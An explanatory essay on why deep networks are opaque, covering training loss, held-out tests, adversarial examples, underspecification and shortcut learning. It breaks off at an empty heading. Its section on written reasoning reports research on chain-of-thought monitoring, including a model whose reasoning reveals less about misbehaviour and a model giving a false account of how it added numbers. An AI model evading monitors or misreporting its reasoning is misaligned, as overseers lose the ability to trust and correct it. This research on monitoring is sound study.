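# The opacity of deep networks and what adversarial failures show about what they have learned

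## What a network is trained to do and what its score measures

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic, with adjustable numbers (weights) at every step. Deep networks recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and produce the text of chatbots. Programmers choose a network's general layout, but a training procedure sets the weights automatically, changing them little by little until the network's outputs match the right answers on a large collection of examples. The resulting network can be very accurate even though nobody has written down the rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, which is why people often call deep networks black boxes. Researchers have also known since 2013 that accurate image networks can give wrong answers after changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice. Understanding either fact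 requires knowing what training optimises and what an accuracy score measures.

### Neurons, layers and weights

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and one more adjustable number, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The output is called the neuron's activation.

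A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and a "deep" network has many layers. For a photograph, the first inputs are the colour values of the pixels. The last layer has one output per category, such as "cow" or "camel", and a final step turns these outputs into probabilities.

A feature is a property of the input that a network detects and uses, such as an edge, a texture or the amount of green in the lower half of a picture. In older kinds of machine learning, engineers designed the features by hand. In deep learning, the network learns its features during training, along with its weights, so nobody has a list of them beforehand.

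The network is a function f(x; θ) of an input x, where θ is the full list of weights. Changing θ changes the function.

### Loss and gradient descent

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong an answer is. For sorting pictures into categories, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of about 0.02, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a confident mistake, with a probability of only 0.02 on the correct category, gives 3.9.

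The training objective is the average loss over n examples, where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct answer and ℓ is the loss on one example:

training loss = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Gradient descent is the method that lowers it. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. One step of gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope:

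new θ = θ − η · (gradient of the loss at θ)

Here η is a small step size. Suppose a toy network has one weight w, its output is w times its input, and its only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6. The squared-error loss is then (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so increasing w lowers the loss. With η = 0.05, the first step moves w to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The second step moves w to 2.28 and the loss falls to about 2.07. The steps get shorter as w approaches 3, where the loss is zero. A real network has millions or billions of weights, but the arithmetic for each is the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes how developers in practice update the weights after each small batch of examples rather than after a pass through the whole collection.

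The training loss depends only on the network's outputs and the correct answers. A rule that reaches the right answers for a bad reason therefore has the same loss as one that reaches them for a good reason.

### A training optimum is one of many

Training has no single best setting of the weights to find, because many settings compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list θ but leaves every output the same. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many other changes that preserve the function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

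All of those settings compute the same function, so there could still be a single best function. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) makes that unlikely too when a network has more weights than training examples. Fitting one example exactly gives one equation that the weights must satisfy, so n examples give n equations in N unknown weights. That should leave N − n directions in which the weights can move without spoiling the fit. Cooper proved that this count is right, except in special cases that an arbitrarily small change to the data removes. The proof assumes that the neurons' fixed function is smooth and, to guarantee that a perfect fit exists, that the last hidden layer is wide enough. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples, the perfect settings form a surface of 950,000 dimensions. The theorem does not cover networks with fewer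 weights than examples, though the swaps and rescalings also work there.

Experiments fit this picture. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) reports continuous paths between pairs of separately trained image networks along which the loss stays very close to its value at the two ends. Low-loss settings look more like one connected region than like separate valleys. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reviews later work on when the loss stays low even along a straight line between two trained networks. A leading conjecture is that it usually does after the neurons are suitably reordered.

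A training optimum is any setting of the weights at which the average error on the training examples is low. A training run can reach different optima depending on chance factors, such as the random starting weights. Networks at different optima roughly agree on the training examples but may disagree on other inputs. Researchers call it underspecification when networks also score equally well on held-out tests but still behave differently elsewhere.

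### What the training loss stands in for

The answers to the training examples are already known, so users care about how a network behaves on other inputs. This behaviour can be measured in more than one way.

The expected loss is the average over everything that the source of the examples could produce:

expected loss = average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over all pairs (x, y) from the source P

P is a probability distribution that specifies how often each kind of input and answer occurs. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* suggests imagining an infinite stream of fresh examples from the same distribution as the training data. Nobody can compute this average exactly, because nobody knows P.

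The worst-case loss looks at the surroundings of a single input:

worst-case loss at x = largest value of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all changes δ no bigger than ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. For pictures, it is often the most that any one pixel may change. The worst-case loss at an input is the highest loss that any change within this budget can produce. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) average it over the data distribution to measure the network as a whole. The worst-case loss is never below the ordinary loss at the same input, because "no change" is one of the allowed changes, but the ordinary loss sets no upper limit on it.

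### What a held-out test estimates

A low training loss does not guarantee a low expected loss. Dive into Deep Learning compares a network to a student who has memorised the answers to previous years' exams and freezes at a new question. Large networks can memorise their training data in this way, even when the labels are random.

The standard remedy is a held-out test, in which developers keep some examples from the same source out of training and measure accuracy on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning relies. The weights are fixed before the test and do not depend on the test examples, so the share of mistakes is an ordinary sample average, like the result of an opinion poll, and it approaches the true error rate as the sample grows.

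Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates how many test examples are needed to estimate a network's error. By the usual bell-curve approximation, about 10,000 are enough for 95% confidence that the measured error is within one percentage point of the true error. A stricter bound that holds for any sample size requires about 15,000. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many examples. The calculation assumes that developers use the test set only once. If they look at the score, adjust the network and test again, the new network is no longer independent of the test examples.

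Reusing a test set seems to do less damage in practice than theory allows. *train test split* (2025) recounts how the researcher Recht rebuilt a widely used test set by the original process and ran years of published models on it. The models kept their ranking, which is good evidence against overfitting to the old test. But their accuracy was lower on the new set, because even a careful attempt to repeat the original process had produced slightly different data.

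All of this depends on same-source sampling, the assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI competitions, argues that this assumption is fundamental but often treated as a minor detail. Developers usually meet it by splitting one pool of data at random, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) objects that data in nature do not come shuffled, and that shuffling them discards useful information. For example, the handwritten digits behind a famous benchmark were originally collected from different writers under different conditions. The benchmark's makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers, which meant the test could no longer show how a network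 copes with an unfamiliar group of writers.

Distribution shift is a difference between the kinds of input a network is trained on and the kinds it receives in use. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the students from the patients almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. It would also have scored high on held-out samples from the same pool, but it would probably have been useless on real patients.

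### The cows and the camels

A made-up set of 1,000 photographs contains 500 of cows and 500 of camels. In 980 of them, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. Of the other 20, ten show a cow on sand and ten show a camel on grass.

Now consider a rule that ignores the animal and goes by the background: grass means cow, sand means camel. It gets 980 photographs right, or 98%. It also gets every single cow on sand wrong. In terms of loss, a network that puts a probability of 0.98 on whichever animal matches the background has an average loss of about 0.10, against 0.69 for coin-tossing. Its loss on a cow on sand is 3.9, but such photographs are too rare to move the average much. Suppose that a rival rule goes by the shape of the animal and fails on 30 photographs because the animal is blurred or far away. It gets 970 right. Judged by average error, the background rule is the better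 of the two. (A real network can mix both signals, and often will.)

A held-out test does not expose the problem. On 10,000 new photographs from the same source, the background rule would again score 98%, give or take about 0.3 points, and this would be a correct estimate of its accuracy on that source. If each animal appeared equally often on each background, the rule would score 50%. On photographs showing only cows on beaches, it would score zero. The shape rule would score about 97% in all these cases, as long as blurred pictures did not become more common.

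Arjovsky and colleagues offered the example as a thought experiment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) explains that models are drawn to the background because it is an easy signal and relying on it "barely hurts the loss". *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns the example into a test with artificial data. In this test, the background matches the animal 95%, 97% or 99% of the time, and the numbers encoding the background are a hundred times larger than those encoding the animal.

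Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found evidence for the cow example in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows by the sea. A few pictures prove little, so their main experiment used camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras at fixed spots in the wild. They trained a network to classify animals at ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of photographs taken at the same locations on other days, and 41% of photographs from nine new locations in the same region with the same animals.

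Background is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the error fell to 8% at the old locations and 20% at the new ones, which is still more than double. The crops kept a little of the scenery, but lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary from place to place. The network is old by now, but *WildIng* (2026) still uses the photographs, pairing them with pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across regions.

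### Average error and worst-case error

A photograph of a cow on a beach is a different image, from a source that mixes images in different proportions. The worst-case loss covers a photograph that the network already gets right and all the almost identical images around it. A held-out test checks the network on that photograph but not on the images around it.

More test photographs would not help much, because each image has far too many neighbours. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale image can go up by a fixed amount, go down by that amount or stay the same, the image has about 10³⁷⁴ variants. If only a handful of them fool the network, a random sample will almost never include one. The expected loss can therefore be close to zero while the worst-case loss is high around nearly every input.

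In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They then used the network's gradients to alter each test image in a single step meant to increase the loss, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Accuracy dropped to 6.4%, though a change of this size is visible to a person. Images altered in this way to make a network fail are called adversarial examples.

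A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If the background rule classified photographs by the average colour of the scene, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 would change that average by at most 0.01, so only photographs near the border between green and beige would be at risk. The rule would resist small changes very well and still get every cow on sand wrong. Conversely, good performance across many locations does not guarantee that a network will withstand a calculated change to the pixels. Researchers who study such attacks therefore report ordinary accuracy separately. The public leaderboard RobustBench, as *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it, lists two accuracies for each model, one on the standard test set and one under a fixed combination of four attacks.

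## In what sense a deep network is a black box

Anyone with a copy of a deep network can read every weight and, given enough time, recompute any of its outputs by hand, so "black box" is an odd name for it. People use the term for three different situations, and publishing the weights would resolve only one of them.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and opacity

The simplest obstacle is secrecy. A company that scores loan applications may refuse to show its network to outsiders, so a rejected applicant cannot examine it. A second obstacle is lack of expertise. A doctor might have every file of a diagnostic program and still be unable to read the code. Opacity is a third obstacle, and it affects even experts with full access. They have the weights and know how the training worked, but they cannot say what rule the network follows or why it gave a particular answer.

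In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by secrecy or lack of expertise from opacity caused by a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the scale at which people reason. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also sets the first two causes aside and deals only with the opacity that "vexes skilled and knowledgeable creators and users".

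Open-weight models show that a network can be opaque even to specialists who can study its weights for as long as they like. The developer of such a model publishes the weights for anyone to download, though it may still withhold the training data. Developers face the same opacity in their own models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a model built by their employer, Anthropic, and wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the mechanisms behind such models' abilities are mostly unknown.

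### A linear model with a million coefficients

Perhaps deep networks are opaque only because they are big. A very large linear model is a good test of this idea. It multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

output = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ, with m = 1,000,000

Nobody can keep a million coefficients in mind. Creel discusses computer scientist Zachary Lipton's criterion that a model is "simulatable" if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. At one multiplication per second, a single prediction from this model with a million coefficients would take nearly twelve days, so the model is not simulatable.

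Yet general questions about the model have exact answers. Raising input number 7 by one unit always changes the output by w₇, whatever the other inputs are. If every input can change by up to ε, the output can change by at most ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₘ|). A laptop can compute this bound in a fraction of a second, and it holds for every possible combination of input values, including those nobody has tested.

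A single ReLU neuron already breaks this pattern, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a neuron computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. If x₂ is 0.5, raising x₁ from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the output at zero. If x₂ is 0.9, the same change raises the output by 0.1. As long as the same neurons stay switched on, a ReLU network behaves like a linear model, and an analyst can write down the exact coefficients that apply to one photograph. But a layer of 100 such neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 10³⁰, and the coefficients may be different for the next photograph.

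So size is only part of the problem. The linear model is too large to survey, but it has a short description that covers every case. Nobody knows of such a description for most deep networks, though nobody has proved that none exists.

### What philosophers have meant by opacity

The standard definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly everything that bears on whether to trust its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Opacity that is not essential can end, and Humphreys accepts that it would disappear from a simulated step if mathematicians found an exact solution to the equations that scientists now have to simulate.

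The definition doesn't specify which elements are relevant. Humphreys says that this depends on the kind of process, and that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to count. The million-coefficient model is therefore opaque if every coefficient is relevant, but transparent if the general formula is enough. A file of published weights is much like a complete record of the molecules in a glass of water, which the physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted by Humphreys, said would be "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature.

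Creel separates three things a person might know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, with particular hardware and data. Having one does not guarantee the others. For example, when cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, a perfect understanding of the software will not reveal the fault.

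Deep networks do badly on functional transparency in particular. Programmers know the training procedure very well, but they don't know the algorithm that training produced. Engineers can log every step of a run, and Creel grants that for smaller networks they could trace an image through all the neurons to its final label. They would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

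Creel also criticises Humphreys's claim that simulations are opaque because they run too fast to follow. A pocket calculator is also too fast to follow, but anyone can check its work afterwards. Being able to follow a single input through to its output does not make a program transparent either, since some paths are trivially easy to follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks whether scientists can use a network they do not understand to understand something else. She argues that they can, and that the real obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. She supports this by comparing three networks that she takes to be equally opaque.

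- One network identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the link is strong.
- Another, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts future illness. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so that having had the test reveals little. The network may partly track doctors' decisions to order tests, which makes the link weaker.
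- The last one guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women at telling a gay person from a straight one. Its developers offered this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but they also acknowledged that the network picks up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. Here the link is very weak.

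In a later paper, Sullivan calls opacity "largely an external problem" of this kind. The comparison is persuasive about understanding the world, but it doesn't explain the network's own behaviour. Judging a link also requires some idea of what the network responds to. Sullivan allows for this by recommending saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, to catch a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow. A strong link in one setting also may not extend to another. The melanoma network learned mainly from images of white skin, and Sullivan notes that it is unreliable on other skin tones.

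### From opacity to unpredictability

Opacity matters for safety mainly because of an argument about prediction:

1. Nobody wrote the rule that the network follows, so there is no design to consult.
2. The weights fix every output, but nobody knows how to turn them into a general account of the rule.
3. Tests cover a tiny share of the possible inputs.
4. So nobody can derive how the network will behave on inputs unlike the tested ones.

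A deep network is a black box in the sense that people cannot derive in advance how it will treat a whole class of inputs. The network is not random, and anyone can find out what it does with a particular input by running it. Being unable to derive its behavior on a class of inputs also does not imply that it will behave badly on them.

Reading the rule a program follows can reveal faults that testing misses. Imagine a program that adds any two numbers from 00000 to 99999 correctly, except when a carry has to travel from the last digit through all the others, as in 55,555 + 44,445. This happens when the last digits add up to at least 10 (45 of the 100 possible pairs) and each of the other four pairs adds up to exactly 9 (10 of the 100). The program therefore fails on 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or 0.0045%, of the ten billion possible sums, which is 450,000 failures. Its true accuracy is 99.9955%, and a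 random test of 10,000 sums would miss the fault about 64% of the time. A programmer who could read the rule would find every failure without running any tests.

Premise 2 is the one that research might overturn. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) gives a detailed account of the algorithm inside networks trained to add and subtract, and the argument no longer applies to any network for which such an account is complete. But fully knowing the rule would not always make the output easy to predict. Creel points out that for some programs, running them may be the quickest way to learn the output.

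### Statistical guarantees

A held-out test treats the network as a black box and gives a sound estimate of its error rate whatever rule the network follows. On this view, an explanation of that rule is desirable but not necessary. Creel notes that the results theorists proved about the perceptron, a very simple network from 1958, rarely carry over to modern networks, but the held-out test does not depend on them.

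For many purposes this objection is right. A post office that uses a network to sort letters by postcode needs to know only the network's error rate, provided that the handwriting stays much the same and a misdirected letter does little harm. But the guarantee covers only the average over one source of inputs. It no longer holds under distribution shift, and the carry example shows that a statement about the average can be true even when the network has a systematic fault.

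Rare failures are a problem even when the source of the inputs never changes. If a network passes all of n independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate p is below about 3/n, a limit found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. With 10,000 clean tests the limit is 0.03%. At that rate, a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of each failure, which the test result doesn't measure.

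### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They gave patients aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing why it steadies mood. Relying on explanations has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes as much breast tissue as possible, because a plausible theory predicted that it would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. If trials are much more dependable than theories, choosing a less accurate network because people can understand it may lead to more deaths.

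Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and that designers should take this preference seriously. They are responding to critics who call choosing interpretability over accuracy a "lethal prejudice". They have a point, since an accurate tool helps nobody if it isn't used. Creel reports that doctors do neglect diagnostic aids that reduce errors, partly because the aids offer no reasons. But whether people will use a network is a separate question from whether anyone can foresee what it will do.

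A drug trial justifies giving the drug only for the condition and the kind of patient it covered, and a good test record likewise justifies using a network only for the task and the kind of patient it covered. Users can easily step outside those limits, as a case described by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues shows. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The forecast was correct because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. Using the same scores to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger.

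Testing on more cases from the same records would have confirmed the forecast without revealing the danger. Seeing the rule would have revealed it, and so would carefully examining how the records came about. Defenders of black boxes can fairly say that examining the records requires no insight into the network, though someone must think of the right question beforehand.

### Answers that can be checked

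Suppose a network gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the network found them. Mathematical proofs can work the same way. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated is true, even if the proof came from a network that nobody understands. Creel remarks that checking a long computer-aided proof line by line might take a person more than a lifetime. With a proof checker, mathematicians can rely on a program that people wrote and can inspect, instead of trusting the proof's author.

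This objection succeeds completely where it applies. The network is as unpredictable as before, but this does no harm because the checker rejects a bad proof before anyone relies on it. A mathematician must still check that the formal statement matches the intended question, which is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof.

Most uses of deep networks have no such checker. No program can confirm from a photograph that a mole is harmless; that takes a biopsy, or years of waiting. Some outputs are actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, and checking them afterwards is too late. Even where a checker exists, it checks only one answer at a time. A thousand correct proofs do not show that the next one will be correct, and they show even less about what the same network will do when someone asks it for medical advice.

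### Written reasoning

Many language models now produce a chain of thought, a passage of working in ordinary language, before they answer. This seems to supply the missing explanation of how the model reached its answer. There is good reason to take it seriously, because a language model generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far, so the written working can serve as scratch paper for calculations too long to do in one go. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitoring the chain of thought has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but that this may be fragile, because changes in training methods, data or scale could undermine it.

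A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

The researchers traced the computation and found instead that two processes had run side by side. One worked with rough sizes, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using features that act like an entry in a memorised table to get a total ending in 5 from a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in the traced computation corresponded to carrying a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest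 that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes, and that its explanations imitate the ones in its training text.

An experiment supports the tracing. The same table entry was active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the entry does the adding. However, their tracing method works on a simplified copy of the model, and they found its results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a "Clock" method, which also differs from the school method. It is similar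 to moving a clock's hand forward five hours from 9 to reach 2.

The addition case shows that a model can give a fluent and plausible account of a method it did not use, and that nobody could have discovered this from the text alone. It is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have been part of the working. If the model had written out the digits first and then used them, the text would have been part of the computation.

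How much a chain of thought reveals varies between models and can change with training. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for its Astra model, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains models to keep as much information as possible about the final output in their chain of thought. The method substantially restored monitoring in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it helped with ordinary models on three benchmarks.

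Models can also reason without writing out the steps. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku routinely performs several intermediate steps internally before producing its next piece of text. When it was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, part of the computation went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although the word "Texas" appeared nowhere in the text. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A monitor that reads only the text would miss this intermediate step, which the researchers found by interpreting the network's internals.

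## Why a good test score does not settle what was learned

A held-out test measures how often a network is right, and many different rules can be right equally often. If a developer trains the same network twice and both copies score 84%, the score does not show whether the copies will behave very differently on inputs from another source, or whether both have learned the same bad rule.

### Underspecification

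In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. The pipeline consists of the network's layout, the training data, the training procedure and the held-out test. Underspecification matters when those networks behave differently on data from another source, because nothing in the pipeline selects the ones that do better there.

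One of their examples is a simple epidemic model rather than a neural network. It has two unknown numbers: β, the number of people one patient infects per day at the outset, and D, the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so they determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a rate of 0.2, and so does β = 1.2 with D = 1. Both pairs fit the early counts, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak and the second predicts about 1.5%. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts. Epidemiologists choose between such pairs using outside information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

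D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more common explanation of why networks fail in use, the structural-conflict view. On this view, the training data conflict with what users need, so the network with the best test score has to rely on a misleading signal. For instance, doctors often draw in ink around moles they suspect are cancerous. A network trained on photographs of these moles scores best if it uses the ink, but the ink will be missing when the network judges a mole before a doctor does. The cow and camel photographs show the same kind of conflict, since the background rule outscored the shape rule.

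If a structural conflict causes the defects, identically trained networks should share them, but if the cause is an underspecified pipeline, the defects should differ from network to network.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, tried to turn underspecification into a quantity:

degree of underspecification = volume(H′) / volume(H)

H is the set of all networks that a given architecture allows. H′ is the largest subset of H in which every network has a low loss on the training and held-out data, but any two networks disagree on nearly every input from elsewhere. The larger H′ is relative to H, the larger the share of possible networks that pass the test but disagree outside it.

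The definition is useful as an illustration, but its last condition is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks Teney and colleagues apply it to. If network A disagrees with B on almost every input, and B disagrees with C on almost every input, then A and C must mostly agree, because there are only two possible answers. In practice, the researchers train several networks at once, penalize them for responding to the same changes in the input, and take the number of accurate networks they can obtain as a sign of how underspecified the task is.

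### Changing only the random seed

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In training, it typically sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, choices that nobody expects to matter.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each copy used a different random seed. Their accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points, but two copies typically gave different answers on 16% of the photographs. When the researchers heavily pixelated the test photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

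This result only partly supports underspecification. The copies lost 56 points on average, and changing the seed shifted that loss by only a few points either way, so most of the failure was common to all of them.

The medical evidence supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed in the last stage of training. Performance varied more between networks on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. The small sample of 287 images from the new camera did not easily explain the difference. Two of the networks gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the new one. A similar experiment on skin conditions was less conclusive because chance could account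 for most of the variation between skin types.

The language experiment is the clearest evidence against a structural conflict. Developers usually fine-tune BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, by training it further on a particular task. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times, changing only the seeds. On one task, working out which noun a pronoun refers to, all 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then used sentences whose wording settles the answer but in which a stereotype about men's and women's jobs might mislead. The correlation between each network's preferences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and had almost nothing to do with accuracy. A network could therefore score well without relying heavily on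 the stereotype, and its reliance depended largely on the seed.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a much larger effect. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the same BERT model to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

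The researchers then tested the networks on diagnostic pairs of sentences. In the most revealing group, the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. A network that answers "implied" whenever the words overlap gets all of these pairs wrong, while guessing gets half of them right.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
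| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

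The networks' ordinary test scores span 1.2 points, while their scores on the first kind of sentence span 66. A developer who trained one network and saw it score 84% on the ordinary test could not tell from that score how well it would do on those sentences.

Picking the network with the best ordinary score would not help much either. Among the 100 networks that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned for the same task, the ranking on the ordinary test had almost no relationship to the ranking on these diagnostic sentences. Small differences between ordinary scores may not even be real. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of the same size of BERT on another task. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated spread in true error was only 0.21 points. Most of the rest came from which examples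 happened to be in the test. (A larger version of BERT was much less stable, and most of its spread was real.)

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that are equally easy for training to reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises later work by Juneja and colleagues that fits this idea. The networks that did fairly well on the diagnostic sentences used grammar, while those that failed treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The two groups were in separate basins, or low regions, of the loss.

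The last row of the table needs a different explanation, because changing the seed made almost no difference there. None of the 100 networks scored above 4% on passive sentences, so all of them had learned something that fails on such sentences.

### What a shortcut is

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions, such as those of real use. They narrow down the set of all possible rules in steps. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass a held-out test, because the rest have merely memorised the training examples. Shortcuts are the rules that pass this test but, unlike the intended rule, stop working when conditions change.

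In a toy task, researchers trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger. A network could therefore pass the held-out test by using shape, the number of white pixels or location. This network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right feature to use, and people expect it to be because of what they already know about stars and moons.

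A shortcut is a kind of rule, whereas underspecification concerns the range of networks that a pipeline can return. Either can occur without the other mattering much. When the doctor and the lawyer swap places, networks from different BERT training runs vary in how much they rely on word overlap, so the pipeline is underspecified and some of its networks use a shortcut. On passive sentences, all of the networks rely on word overlap. In the first case, a developer can train several copies and keep the one that does best on diagnostic sentences, but in the second, no copy is good, so the developer has to change the data or the training method.

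### Texture and shape

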